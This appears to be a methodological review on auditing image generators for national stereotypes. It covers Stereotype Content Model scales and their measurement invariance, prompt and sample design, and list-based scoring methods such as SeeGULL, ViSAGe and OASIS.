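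The model has also worked for ethnic groups. *Mapping Ethnic Stereotypes and Their Antecedents in Russia* (Grigoryev, Fiske and Batkhina, 2019) mapped the 60 largest ethnic minorities and immigrant groups in Russia and found four clusters. It also reports that research in nearly 50 countries has supported the SCM.

All this evidence concerns patterns within each country, and the same pattern can appear in two countries whose scores aren't comparable. A Celsius thermometer and a Fahrenheit thermometer both show that July is hotter than January, but the difference between their readings is meaningless. Clusters and correlations can't show whether two countries' scales share a zero point. Cuddy and colleagues acknowledge that people in different cultures may understand warmth and competence differently.

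### What the re-analysis of published data found

Friehs and colleagues ran the three tests on these scales, using 107 datasets from 66 publications, with 31,673 participants. Of the datasets, 78 were in English and 29 in German. Most of the ratings concerned social groups, but some concerned faces, companies and animals. For each of 1,093 things that people had rated, they tested whether the items formed one warmth factor and one competence factor. They then tested whether the items worked the same way for the different groups in the same dataset.

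Reliability was good, averaging above 0.8 for both dimensions. But only about 35% of the 1,093 models had the expected structure, and only 11.4% also had loadings and intercepts equal enough to compare averages without risking bias. Only five of the 107 datasets fully met these conditions for every group that the original publication compared.

A scale can be reliable even when its factor structure is poor. If raters treat "competitive" partly as a sign of hostility, the item measures warmth as well as competence, but ratings on all the competence items may still rise and fall together.

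The figure of eight in nine combines two kinds of failure. In 711 of the 1,093 cases, the structure was wrong before any comparison between groups, and another 33 had no second group in the dataset to be compared with. Of the 349 that were compared, 125 (36%) passed. An auditor whose items form two clean factors therefore has a better chance than the overall figure suggests, though still a poor one.

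Several features of the analysis may have made the results look worse than they are. Many of the samples were small for this method, which some methodologists consider too strict about minor deviations. Friehs and colleagues also treated ratings of different groups by the same people as if they came from different people. They could obtain data from only 36% of the eligible English-language studies and 72% of the German ones, and it is unknown whether the missing studies would have had better results.

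A failed test also does not mean that the difference between two groups is false. In Froehlich and Schulte's German survey, one misread item out of four could shift a group's warmth score by at most one point, which is less than the 1.11-point gap between immigrants from Italy and those from Tunisia. But a one-point shift on a single item would be enough to produce the much smaller gap between immigrants from African countries and those from China, so the test matters most for small differences between nationalities.

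Switching to another model of social perception, such as the ABC model, may not help. Friehs and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether the scales of other models have a better structure. They cite a study by Hussey and Hughes of 15 established scales from social and personality psychology, in which 76% of the tests of structure gave mixed or poor results.

### How much of the score is liking

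Warmth and competence items may fail to separate because people rate groups they like higher on everything. *Extracting the Evaluations of Stereotypes* tested this in three Spanish samples of about 300 people each, who rated Roma people, firefighters or people with Down syndrome. The 13 items covered competence, morality and sociability. The study used a bi-factor model, in which each answer reflects a general factor shared by all items and one specific factor, such as competence.

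The general factor accounted for 60% of the items' shared variation in ratings of Roma people, 78% for firefighters and 57% for people with Down syndrome. Without it, the items gave little reliable information about the specific dimensions, with reliability of 0.38 or lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, in eight of nine cases. The exception was competence ratings for people with Down syndrome, whose reliability of 0.66 is still too low to rely on.

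Participants also placed the group between opposites such as "bitter" and "sweet", to test whether the general factor measured liking. These ratings correlated moderately with the general factor (0.49 to 0.60), so the factor may include something besides liking, such as a tendency to tick high numbers on a scale with only positive words. A model with only the general factor fitted much worse, so liking alone couldn't explain the answers.

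If images of one nationality score lower on warmth and competence by a similar amount, raters may have just found those pictures less appealing. An auditor can add a few items about general liking and check whether the difference in competence remains after controlling for liking. A mixed result, such as higher warmth with lower competence, is more informative because general liking would push both scores in the same direction.

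### "Society thinks" and "I think"

Most studies of this kind try to capture shared beliefs by asking how society views a group. *‘Society thinks they are cold and/or incompetent, but I do not’* (Kotzur, Veit and colleagues, 2020) compared this wording with questions about people's own views. Personal ratings were more favourable, but only on dimensions where the group had a poor reputation. German participants rated rich people as warmer than they thought society did, but no more competent, and elderly people as more competent but no warmer. They rated Turks higher on both warmth and competence.

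Kotzur and colleagues tested for measurement invariance before comparing the two wordings, and had to abandon several comparisons because the items did not work the same way under both wordings for physicians, Germans or Italian migrants. To avoid making respondents guess what society thinks, they propose measuring a shared stereotype by averaging personal views.

"How competent does this person look to you?" and "How competent would most people in your country find this person?" measure different things. When raters judge named groups, the personal question raises the scores of the groups with the worst reputations. If the same happens with pictures, the personal question will show smaller differences between nationalities, and switching to it between two audits could make the generator seem to have improved.

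### Adapting the scale in eight countries

One response to these failures is to stop requiring identical items. Schemmerling, Friehs and colleagues tried this in *Comparing Social Perceptions of Culturally Emic Protagonists Using the Stereotype Content Model* (2023), with 2,901 people, mainly students, in Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Portugal, Spain, Switzerland, the UK and the US. They used four languages and six translated items per dimension. Participants rated how society views the head of state, physicians and the movement against COVID measures.

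For each country, the researchers dropped items with loadings below 0.40 and ranked the rest by their loadings. They then matched items across countries by rank instead of meaning, because different cultures may express the same idea best in different words. For example, the highest-ranked warmth item could be "honest" in Brazil and "trustworthy" in Germany. In the full version of the method, people in each country write their own items, but this study used existing translations.

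The analysis covered 19 combinations of countries. The table gives some of the results, showing how many of the three targets had comparable averages.

| Countries | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| UK and US | 3 | 1 |
| Spain and Argentina | 3 | 2 |
| Portugal and Brazil | 1 | 1 |
| Spain and Portugal | 1 | 1 |
| Argentina and Brazil | 3 | 3 |
| All eight countries | 2 | 0 |

Warmth passed the test of equal loadings for all three targets across all eight countries, which suggests that it means much the same thing in each country. Competence failed even the test of structure in 25 of its 57 analyses. Most of the dropped competence items concerned influence and assertiveness, so competence may have a common core of ability while the rest varies between cultures. The cause could also be technical, because some of the competence scales had only three items left.

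A shared language was again a poor predictor of whether two countries would pass. Portugal and Brazil, which both used Portuguese items, passed in two of six cases, while Argentina and Brazil passed in all six with items in different languages, a pattern that a translation check would not have predicted.

The test results are somewhat unstable. Warmth ratings of the head of state failed the test of structure when only Portugal and Brazil were compared, but passed when the researchers added Spain and Argentina. This is probably because the measures of fit describe the whole set of countries, so good fit in two countries can hide poor fit in the other two. An auditor with raters in many countries should therefore also test the countries in pairs. Many of the passes also relied on only two items that worked the same way in all the countries.

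Heads of state and physicians aren't nationalities, and how they actually behave differs from country to country, so the results for a scale about "Italians", or about images of Italians, could be better or worse.

### Whose stereotype the audit measures

Even a perfectly invariant scale will give different results in two countries if people there hold different stereotypes. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Think The “Typical” Member Of A Group Looks Like Them* describes a 2011 experiment by Roland Imhoff and colleagues that shows that such differences extend to faces. Participants in Germany and Portugal looked at 770 pairs of pictures, all made by computer from the same composite photograph of a man, each distorted differently. They chose the more European-looking picture in each pair, and the researchers averaged the chosen pictures for each country.

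The German average of the typical European face had lighter hair, and the Portuguese one was darker, with wider-set eyes. Other people rated the German version as more German-looking and the Portuguese version as more Portuguese-looking.

If an image generator draws "a European person" with fair hair, German raters may consider the result typical, while Portuguese raters may consider it a northern stereotype. Both panels have understood the question, but the average of their answers would represent neither group's view. Because the ratings show how the images look to a particular group, the auditor has to name that group when reporting the result.

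Raters' own nationality matters most when they judge their compatriots. In the European survey by Cuddy and colleagues, Spanish and Portuguese participants rated their own nation as warmer than participants from other countries did, and Dutch and Belgian participants rated theirs as more competent. German participants, however, rated Germany as less competent than others did. An audit of how the world sees Germans should report German raters' scores separately, as that survey did.

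### What an auditor may compare

None of these studies used generated images, so an auditor needs to repeat the tests on ratings of the generated images. Friehs and colleagues recommend more than three items per dimension, which lets an auditor drop some. Schemmerling and colleagues calculated that their smallest national sample, 273 people, was enough to test a six-item scale.

- **Two nationalities, one panel of raters.** The averages are comparable if the items have the same structure, loadings and intercepts for images of both nationalities. If one or two items fail, the auditor can let them differ in the model, provided at least two per dimension still hold.
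- **Two panels from different countries.** Comparing their averages requires the same three tests across the panels, as well as reference images to reveal a general habit of scoring high or low.
- **Gaps instead of levels.** When only the intercepts differ between panels, the auditor can still compare the gap that each panel sees between two nationalities. The intercept is part of both scores and disappears when one is subtracted from the other. In the example above, raters in country B would mark down "sincere" for Italians and Ethiopians alike, which lowers both averages by 0.25 and leaves the gap unchanged. This works only if each panel reads the items in the same way for both nationalities.
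- **Items that don't form two factors.** Here the auditor has no warmth or competence score to report. A single panel's answers to "friendly" or "skilled" can still describe how it saw the pictures, item by item.
- **Images and a published survey.** An auditor shouldn't subtract a survey's score for "Italians" from the score for images of Italians, because the raters, the wording and the thing they rated have all changed. Checking whether nationalities come out in a similar order is safer, since a shift that affects all of them equally leaves the order intact.

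## Designing the prompts and the image sample

The prompts determine what an auditor can measure with a working scale. A prompt can name a group, such as "an Ethiopian person", so raters can judge the traits of the people in the images. It can also name a trait, such as "a competent person", so the auditor can record which groups appear.

### Naming the group or naming the trait

Prompts that name a group, such as Ethiopians, test portrayal, or how the generator draws members of that group, while prompts that name a trait and leave nationality open test representation, or whom the generator draws. The results can differ if a generator makes Ethiopians look skilled and confident whenever a prompt names them, but draws only Europeans when prompted for a competent person. An audit using only group prompts would find nothing wrong with how competent Ethiopians look, and would miss that they never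 appear when the prompt names only the trait.

In a fixed collection of photographs, a researcher could calculate one result from the other by counting how many people belong to each group. A generator makes new images for every prompt, and the images from different prompts may not be consistent with each other, so an auditor who wants both results has to run both tests.

Naming the trait in the prompt works poorly for nationality, because someone has to recognise the nationality in the picture. The AI judges that Dai and colleagues used could rarely do this, and people find it hard too. In *SoS*, Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026) had three annotators with German, Indian and Chinese backgrounds choose which of five cultures best described each of 450 generated images. Their agreement was 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The images were difficult because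 many of the prompts named one culture in the language of another.

Viewers often recognise a person's nationality in an image from stereotyped clues. They may identify a man in a sombrero as Mexican but not a man in a plain shirt, so a count based on their judgements would miss the Mexicans whom the generator draws without a stereotype. Naming the nationality in the prompt avoids this problem because the auditor already knows which group each image belongs to. It is therefore the better main design for nationality, although it covers only the groups on the auditor's list and can't show which groups are missing from images of competent people in general.

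### Reverse correlation: picturing a stereotype without AI

Psychologists had a way of turning stereotypes into pictures before image generators existed. The method, reverse correlation, is the one behind the German and Portuguese pictures of a typical European face. It has four steps:

1. Researchers take a blurred photograph, usually an average of many faces, and add random visual noise to make hundreds of slightly different versions.
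2. A participant sees two versions at a time and picks the one that looks more like a member of some group, such as managers.
3. The researchers average the noise from all the chosen versions and add it to the original photograph. Accidental differences mostly cancel out, while features that the participant kept choosing remain.
4. Other people rate the resulting face without knowing which group it represents.

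The people making the faces don't have to think about warmth or competence while they choose. If the raters still see a difference in competence, it must come from those choices.

*Warmth and competence in your face! Visual encoding of stereotype content* (Imhoff, Woelki and colleagues, 2013) used the method to test whether both dimensions of the SCM appear in such faces. A pretest with 96 people identified male nursery teachers (warm but less competent) and male managers (competent but cold) as occupations with opposite mixed stereotypes. Another 92 participants, 46 for each occupation, then chose one face from each of 770 pairs. Finally, 92 raters scored the average face for each occupation from 1 to 5.

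The nursery teacher's face scored 3.64 for warmth and 2.87 for competence, and the manager's scored 2.63 and 3.54. The nursery teacher's face also looked more feminine. The differences in warmth and competence remained after the researchers controlled for femininity, although the difference in warmth became much weaker.

A US study applied the method to groups closer to nationality. Hutchings, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Intergroup evaluative bias in facial representations of immigrants and citizens*, had 217 students in California choose one face from each of 400 pairs. About half looked for an immigrant and the rest for a natural-born US citizen. The raters, 290 people living in the US, did not know what the students had been looking for.

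| Judgement | Immigrant faces | Citizen faces |
|---|---|---|
| Competence (1 to 7) | 4.16 | 4.49 |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 7) | 3.52 | 3.81 |
| Share of judgements that the face was White | 57% | 68% |

More than three quarters of the students who made the faces were Asian or Latino, yet raters saw most of the citizen faces as White. The students' feelings about immigrants mostly did not predict how competent or trustworthy their immigrant faces looked. The faces may therefore reflect a widely shared image more than personal dislike, though the study was too small to rule out a weak effect of personal attitudes.

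Hutchings and colleagues had raters judge the face each student made, instead of one average face per group. Averaging removes the variation among the people who made the faces, which can exaggerate the difference between groups. The figures for managers and nursery teachers come from two average faces, so they may be inflated. An audit of an image generator has the same problem if it shows raters one "typical" image per nationality. Raters need to judge many separate images, without seeing the prompts.

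The starting photograph also limits how far the faces can differ. In the US study, every face began as an average of White men. Reverse correlation leaves out clothes and surroundings, which studies using prompts have found to differ most visibly between nationalities.

### Two audits that name the trait

*A Friendly Face* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2023) appears to be the first audit to put traits from a psychological model into prompts and record who the images show. It used the 32 adjectives from the ABC model's 16 trait pairs in prompts such as "portrait of a powerful person", with 12 images for each adjective. Another 24 images of "a person" brought the total to 408 for each of three generators from 2022: DALL-E 2, Midjourney v3 and Stable Diffusion 1.5.

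Some adjectives didn't work as prompts. A request for "a cold person" can produce an image of someone who is freezing, so the researchers replaced "warm", "cold" and "repellent" with "friendly", "unfriendly" and "unpleasant". They also replaced two rare words, "unconfident" and "unassertive", with "meek" and "passive". These changes make the images easier to interpret, but they also change the instrument, so evidence that the original items work doesn't automatically apply to the new ones. "Meek", for example, can suggest gentleness as well as a lack of confidence.

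The three researchers labelled the gender, skin colour and age of the people in the images, and compared the results with predictions from surveys of North American stereotypes. The table shows the predictions for gender and skin colour that they could test most directly. "No difference" means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Prediction | Midjourney | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion |
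|---|---|---|---|
| More men for high agency | Confirmed | No difference | No difference |
| More men for low communion | Confirmed | No difference | Confirmed |
| Lighter skin for high agency | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Lighter skin for progressive beliefs | Confirmed | No difference | Confirmed |
| Lighter skin for high communion | No difference | Reversed | Reversed |

Individual adjectives gave more consistent results than whole dimensions. In all three generators, "poor" tended to produce darker-skinned men and "traditional" darker-skinned women, some of them in the traditional dress of various cultures. The clothing fits the pattern of attire in the Alsudais study, although skin colour is not the same as nationality. Reporting only the average for each dimension would have hidden the result for "poor", because agency as a whole showed no difference in skin colour.

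The differences between generators are hard to interpret. OpenAI had already modified DALL-E 2 to diversify the people it drew when a prompt left their appearance open, which may explain some of its weaker results. The prompts also differed, because Fraser and colleagues added the name of a colour film to those for Midjourney and Stable Diffusion to get realistic photographs. They call their results preliminary because they used only one basic wording and 12 images per adjective.

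A newer and larger audit used the two dimensions of the SCM, again to study gender. In *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) generated 1,344 images in March and April 2025, 576 of them from prompts for a colour portrait photograph of "a person", "a warm person" or "a competent person". The table shows the percentage of images that depicted a woman.

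| Prompt | DALL-E 3 | Stable Diffusion XL | Midjourney 6.1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "person" | 48.4% | 87.5% | 84.4% | 73.4% |
| "warm person" | 45.3% | 81.3% | 87.5% | 71.4% |
| "competent person" | 28.1% | 0% | 42.2% | 23.4% |

The share of women was 71.4% for "warm person", but women were just as common when the prompt mentioned no trait (first row), so "warm" made no measurable difference. Without that baseline, the 71.4% would look like a stereotype of women as warm. "Competent" reduced the share of women by 50 percentage points. Midjourney's 42.2% is half of that generator's baseline, even though it would pass a test for an equal split.

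The lack of an effect for "warm" is weaker evidence than the large effect for "competent", because Fraser and colleagues had dropped "warm" as ambiguous and Weinmann and colleagues tried no other adjective for warmth. An audit could add "friendly", "trustworthy" and "well-intentioned" to see whether the result holds.

The other 768 images came from prompts that named the group, "a man" or "a woman". Among the smiling portraits, women smiled more intensely than men. But almost every face from DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL smiled, and almost none from Midjourney did. Smiling probably affects how warm a person looks, so ratings of warmth would depend heavily on which generator made the image. Researchers should therefore compare nationalities within each generator before pooling the results.

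### The study that is still missing

Searches in late 2026 found no study in which raters from several countries scored images of different nationalities on a full SCM scale. Existing studies have parts of this design. *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (2026) scores images on warmth and competence, but it concerns disability and uses CLIP instead of human raters. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), participants from several countries judged whether images of their own cultures contained stereotypes or demeaning content, but did not use an SCM scale. Ugandan participants found 60% of the images demeaning, possibly because they showed only rural areas and poorer people, even for prompts about the capital, Kampala.

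*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) comes closest in its choice of prompts. The audit tested 27 generators with eight national labels, including Nigerian, Mexican and Korean, and six broader ones, such as Black and Hispanic/Latino. It combined each label with two sexes and eight occupations and requested five images per combination, for a total of 1,120 images per generator (14 × 2 × 8 × 5). It also left out one term at a time to see what each generator produced by default.

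The study measured attractiveness instead of warmth or competence, and all 550 human raters lived in the US. Faces from Nigerian prompts scored lowest on three automatic measures trained on human judgements or labels. On the two main measures, Nigerian faces also scored lower than Black faces, and Mexican faces scored lower than Hispanic/Latino faces. An auditor therefore can't substitute a broad ethnic label for a nationality.

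Attractiveness matters for an SCM audit too, because people tend to judge attractive faces as more competent and trustworthy. An auditor can add a question about attractiveness to the items on general liking.

### Baselines and wordings

An audit of nationality needs images from the same prompt without a nationality, but these aren't a neutral baseline. Ghosh and Caliskan found that Stable Diffusion's images of "a person" were much closer to its images of Americans than to those of Papua New Guineans. Comparing each nationality with "a person" may therefore mean comparing it with a Western nationality. The average over all the nationalities in the audit gives a second reference point, although it depends on which countries the audit includes.

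Naming the same occupation for each nationality helps to separate nationality from status. Raters may find "a German doctor" more competent than "an Ethiopian farmer" because of the jobs, but the jobs can't explain a difference if both prompts name a doctor. If the generator still puts the Ethiopian doctor in a poorer clinic, raters could judge a close crop of the face separately to show how much the surroundings affect their ratings.

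Small changes in wording may matter less than a change of scene. Holtermann and colleagues used "a photo of a German person", "a German person" and "a photorealistic image of a German person", and found that the wording made little difference to their measure. Dai and colleagues varied their prompts more, using a short scene, a second scene and a plain "a photo of" prompt for 246 subjects. An AI judge could identify one of the two contrasting attributes in 33.3% of images from the first scenes, 19.6% from the second scenes and 24.5% from the plain prompts. For some subjects, even the direction of the stereotype changed. The first scenes more often contained hints about the attribute, but the differences remained among those without hints.

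Near-identical phrasings can make a result look more general than it is. An audit should use several activities or settings and pair each one with every nationality. It should also keep the number of people and the framing the same, since these may explain some of the differences between activities in the Alsudais study.

The auditor should also choose the prompts before seeing the results. Dai and colleagues selected scenes that had produced stereotyped images and then generated new images for 300 of them. The average lean toward the stereotype fell from 1.73 to 1.20 points, because some scenes had been selected partly by chance. An auditor who tries many prompts and keeps those with the most striking results has to generate new images for them before reporting a figure.

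### How many images per prompt

The same prompt gives a different image each time, so a single image is an unreliable measure. In the new images that Dai and colleagues generated, the lean of a scene in one set correlated at 0.62 with its lean in another. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how reliable an average over several images would be:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

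Here k is the number of images per prompt and r is the correlation between single images. With r = 0.62, the reliability is 1.86 / 2.24 = 0.83 for three images and would be 0.94 for ten. But the researchers had selected half of these scenes for their stereotyped images and rejected the other half, and this contrast probably raised the correlation. If nationalities differ less from one another and r is only 0.3, the reliability is 0.56 for three images and 0.81 for ten.

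Even when reliability across prompts is high, the estimated difference between two particular nationalities can be imprecise. Suppose raters score images for warmth from 1 to 5, and the scores within each nationality have a standard deviation of 0.8. The approximate 95% margin of error for the difference between two nationalities is then 1.96 × 0.8 × √(2/n), where n is the number of images per nationality.

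| Images per nationality | Margin of error for the difference |
|---|---|
| 5 | ±0.99 points |
| 20 | ±0.50 points |
| 60 | ±0.29 points |
| 100 | ±0.22 points |

Froehlich and Schulte's survey found a 1.11-point gap in warmth between Italian and Tunisian immigrants. If images showed a similar gap, five images of each group might be enough to detect it, but even 60 would be too few to detect a gap as small as the 0.25 points the survey found between African and Chinese immigrants. The real margins of error would be wider, because the formula ignores differences among raters and treats images from the same prompt as independent.

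For a fixed number of images, using more prompts is usually better than making more images from each. Sixty images of one scene give a precise estimate for that scene, but ten images of each of six scenes also show whether the result depends on the scene. With eight nationalities and a version that names no nationality, this design would require 9 × 6 × 10 = 540 images per generator.

### The language of the prompt

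The language of a prompt can change the people in the image even when the meaning stays the same, an effect Holtermann and colleagues call "surface over semantics". They combined 171 national and cultural identities with three wordings and the words "person", "woman" and "man", and had native speakers translate the prompts into 13 languages. Seven generators then each made one image for every English prompt and every translation, using the same random seed, the number that determines the starting noise.

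To measure the effect, the researchers compared each image with two averages, calculated from numerical representations of the images:

score = similarity to images of the named identity − similarity to images made from prompts in the same language

For example, when a Finnish prompt asks for a German man, the score is positive if the image resembles other images of Germans more than it resembles other images made from Finnish prompts. The score is negative if the language has more influence than the named nationality. The score matched the majority judgement of the three annotators in 74% of cases.

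Six of the seven generators had a negative average score, and each of the six showed a strong language effect for at least two languages. "Strong" is relative here and means roughly the lowest quarter of all combinations of generator and language. For example, one version of Stable Diffusion put trees in more than 68% of its images from Finnish prompts, even though the prompts asked for people of 171 different identities. Even for AltDiffusion, the only generator with a positive average, automatic descriptions mentioned a sari in over 16% of the images from Hindi prompts.

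All seven are open models released between 2022 and 2024, and most were designed mainly for English. Newer generators may understand other languages better, but Nano Banana 2 had a higher bias score with Korean prompts, which suggests that the problem remains. Language also affects gender stereotypes, which the multilingual benchmark MAGBIG tests.

An audit that requests images of Germans in German and of Turks in Turkish can't separate the effect of nationality from that of language. The auditor can use a single language for all nationalities, which gives a fair comparison but describes only what users of that language see. Alternatively, the auditor can request every nationality in every language, and then check whether Turks look less competent than Germans in both languages or only when the prompt is in German.

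### Refusals and replaced images

Some requests produce no image, and leaving them out can distort comparisons between generators. Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of the neutral requests that Dai and colleagues made, mostly for prompts about race, religion and profession. The images it did return had the lowest average stereotype score of the four generators, 3.16 out of 5. GPT Image 2, which returned almost every image, had the highest, 3.49.

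The missing images could change that order. In the extreme case where they all scored 0, Nano Banana 2's average would have been 0.788 × 3.16 + 0.212 × 0 = 2.49. If they had all scored 5, it would have been 3.55, higher than GPT Image 2's. An audit should therefore report the refusal rate for each nationality next to the ratings. Refusals can also exclude a nationality altogether, as they did for three countries in the Alsudais study.

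Replacing unsuitable images can hide a pattern in the same way. In their comparison of men and women, Weinmann and colleagues replaced 59 Midjourney images in which the face was missing or too hard to see. That was reasonable for measuring smiles. But if a generator often covers the faces of women from one country with a veil, replacing those images would remove part of the stereotype the audit is meant to measure. The auditor should keep the original images and count them by nationality. Where raters can still judge the originals, the auditor should calculate the results both with and without the replacements.

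## Scoring images against lists of known stereotypes

An auditor can score images without a psychological scale by checking each one against a list of attributes that people commonly associate with the nationality, such as a sombrero for Mexicans. Ideally, people have confirmed that each attribute on the list is a stereotype.

### How SeeGULL collects stereotypes

*SeeGULL* (Jha, Davani and colleagues, 2023) is an English list of stereotypes covering 178 countries. The researchers gave 100 known national stereotypes, two at a time, to the language models PaLM, GPT-3 and T0, which generated new pairs of a group and an attribute. Together with a smaller set for US and Indian states, this produced 80,977 different pairs, many of them noise. The researchers ranked the pairs by how distinctive each attribute was for its country and took the top 1,000 from each of eight world regions.

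Three people living in the region then judged whether they knew of each pair as a commonly held opinion, regardless of whether they shared it. One vote was enough to put a pair on the main list of 7,750 stereotypes, and only 1,171 of these (15%) got all three. By comparison, when Dai and colleagues had twelve people check each of 100 associations from their benchmark, raters said yes in 75.9% of judgements. SeeGULL includes the individual votes, so an auditor who wants only widely known stereotypes can require two or three.

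A second panel of three people also voted on many of the pairs. They identified with a nationality from the region but lived in North America, and they often knew different stereotypes.

| Stereotype | Votes from people living in the region | Votes from people with ties to the region living in North America |
|---|---|---|
| Italians are gangsters | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Colombians are poor | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
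| Nepalese people are mountaineers | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Japanese people are greedy | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Neither panel directly measures what outsiders believe. Members of the second panel know what people in North America say about groups like their own, but other North Americans might answer differently. The panels also had only 89 members from 16 countries, so for most of the 178 countries the local judges came from neighbouring countries.

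Raters could only accept or reject what the language models had produced, so a stereotype missing from that output can't be on the list. Stereotypes that people express in other languages may be missing too. *SeeGULL Multilingual* (2024) reduces this second gap with over 25,000 stereotypes in 23 combinations of language and region.

### ViSAGe: checking images against the list

Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024), in *ViSAGe*, used SeeGULL to audit Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 135 nationalities. The audit had four steps:

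1. Three raters in the United States judged whether an image could show each of SeeGULL's 1,994 attributes. The researchers kept the 385 that all three thought visible, such as "sombrero" and "poor", and dropped the rest, such as "kind" and "talkative".
2. The researchers generated 15 images per nationality, five from each of three short prompts that named only the nationality.
3. Raters saw each image with the nationality's visible stereotypes, mixed with an equal number of random visible attributes that SeeGULL does not link to that nationality. They selected every attribute they could see and drew a box around the evidence. Three raters judged each of the 40,057 pairs of image and attribute, without knowing the nationality.
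4. The researchers compared how often raters selected the stereotypes and the random attributes.

The comparison uses two formulas:

likelihood of an attribute = times raters selected it / times it appeared as an option

stereotypical tendency = average likelihood of the stereotypes / average likelihood of the random attributes

Three raters each judged 15 images, so each attribute was an option 45 times. "Poor" had a likelihood of about 0.5 for Bangladeshis, which would mean raters selected it 22 or 23 times. For Mexicans, the likelihood averaged 0.20 for the stereotypes and 0.09 for the random attributes. The stereotypical tendency is the ratio of these averages, 0.20 / 0.09 = 2.2 (2.17 with unrounded averages). On average, stereotypes of Mexicans were about twice as likely to appear in the images as random attributes.

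If raters never select any of the random attributes, the formula divides by zero and the ratio becomes infinite. This happened for 20 nationalities. The last column below shows the difference between the two likelihoods, which avoids the problem.

| Nationality | Stereotypes | Random attributes | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Togolese | 0.35 | 0.00 | Infinite | 0.35 |
| Thai | 0.01 | 0.00 | Infinite | 0.01 |
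| Nigerian | 0.08 | Below 0.005 | 27.30 | 0.08 |
| Indian | 0.15 | 0.01 | 12.08 | 0.14 |
| Mexican | 0.20 | 0.09 | 2.17 | 0.11 |
| Spanish | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.12 | −0.12 |

Images of Togolese people showed many stereotyped attributes and images of Thai people showed almost none, yet both groups have an infinite ratio. Nigerians have a much higher ratio than Mexicans, even though images of Nigerians showed listed stereotypes less often. An auditor should therefore report both likelihoods and, if ranking nationalities at all, rank them by the difference between the two.

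On average, stereotypes were about three times as likely to appear as random attributes. The published figures for 105 nationalities average roughly 0.12 for stereotypes and 0.04 for random attributes. For 18 of these nationalities, stereotypes were less likely to appear than random attributes. The researchers left out the other 30 nationalities because each had only one visible stereotype.

The result for a single nationality can also depend heavily on its list. ViSAGe treats "Nepali" and "Nepalese" as two groups, and their ratios are 5.94 and 0.62. The list for Sudanese people includes the near-synonyms "thin", "skinny" and "underweight", so one slim person in an image can count three times. Merging such entries and checking the same attributes in images of every nationality would make the comparison fairer. An auditor could then see whether sombreros are more common in images of Mexicans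 than in images of any other nationality.

### Offensive stereotypes and default images

Jha and colleagues scored the offensiveness of each nationality's images by multiplying the average likelihood of its stereotypes by the average offensiveness of the stereotypes that raters found in the images. The offensiveness ratings came from SeeGULL, for which three people in North America had scored each attribute from −1 ("not offensive") to 4 ("extremely offensive") as a generalisation about a group. "Gangsters" scored 4, "poor" 2.3 and "rich" −1. Images of people from Africa, South America and South-East Asia scored higher than images of others. Jordanians, Uruguayans, Gabonese, Laotians and Albanians had the highest scores, while Australians, Swedes, Danes, Norwegians and Nepalese had the lowest.

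The high score for Jordanians is hard to reconcile with the formula. Stereotypes about them had a likelihood of only 0.02, so the product can't exceed 0.08 (0.02 × 4). The published ranking uses normalised scores and may reflect how harsh the stereotypes are more than how often the images show them.

Nobody rated how offensive the images themselves were, and a word has the same offensiveness score for every nationality. In *Back to the Communities*, Ugandans thought that the stereotypes in images of their country could harm tourism, while the Swiss thought the opposite about theirs, because the images showed the idealised Switzerland that the country itself promotes. An audit that reports offensiveness should therefore ask members of the group shown about the images.

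ViSAGe also tested whether a generator's default images resemble stereotyped ones. For each nationality, the researchers generated images from the nationality alone (the default), from the nationality with a listed stereotype ("poor" for Bangladeshis), and from the nationality with an attribute not on its list ("rich"). They compared the sets using CLIP and found that for 121 of the 135 nationalities, the default images were more similar to the stereotyped set than to the set with the unlisted attribute.

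The count of 121 includes both narrow margins, such as similarities of 0.902 and 0.893 for Mexicans, and wider ones, such as 0.962 and 0.905 for Iranians. A harmless, accurate attribute could also produce this result. If many people in a country have dark hair, adding "dark-haired" to the prompt will change the images less than adding "blonde".

The similarity between the stereotyped and non-stereotyped sets is more informative because it shows how much the images change when the prompt does. It was 0.961 for South Sudanese people and 0.800 for Americans, so the images of South Sudanese people changed less. Images of "rich" Bangladeshis also looked much like images of "poor" ones. For some nationalities, a user may still get the stereotype after explicitly asking for something else.

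### OASIS: comparing images with real rates

"Brown" is a listed stereotype of Indians, and ViSAGe counts it whenever raters select it, although many Indians do have brown skin. *OASIS Uncovers* tries to separate stereotypes from accurate portrayal by counting only what exceeds the attribute's true rate in the population:

stereotype score = percentage of images with the attribute − true percentage

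If the result is negative, the score is zero. A generator that shows too few turbans on Iranians is inaccurate, but it isn't repeating the stereotype that Iranians wear them.

The researchers generated 2,000 images per nationality with each of three generators: Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1. They used ChatGPT to list possible stereotypes and CLIP to measure whether each image was closer to a description with the stereotyped attribute or to one without it. The table shows some of the results for the two newer generators.

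| Nationality and attribute | True rate used | Stable Diffusion 3: images | Score | FLUX.1: images | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian, turban | 0.2% | 69.0% | 68.8 | 38.2% | 38.0 |
| Iranian, beard | 34% | 99.7% | 65.7 | 83.5% | 49.5 |
| Indian, turban | 2% | 0.9% | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| Indian, tilak or bindi (forehead marks) | 50% | 59.3% | 9.3 | 86.7% | 36.7 |
| Mexican, moustache | 25% | 34.1% | 9.1 | 84.7% | 59.7 |
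| Mexican, sombrero | 50% | 17.6% | 0 | 58.6% | 8.6 |

When the researchers had no statistics for an attribute, they treated it as a personal choice and assumed a rate of 50%. That is too high for sombreros among Mexicans, and it gives Stable Diffusion 3 a score of zero even though the model put a sombrero in more than one image in six. If the rate were set at 1%, Stable Diffusion 3 would score 16.6 and FLUX.1 would score 57.6. The score is convincing for turbans on Iranians, where the true rate is low and the rate in the images is much higher, but for clothing without statistics it mostly reflects the assumed rate.

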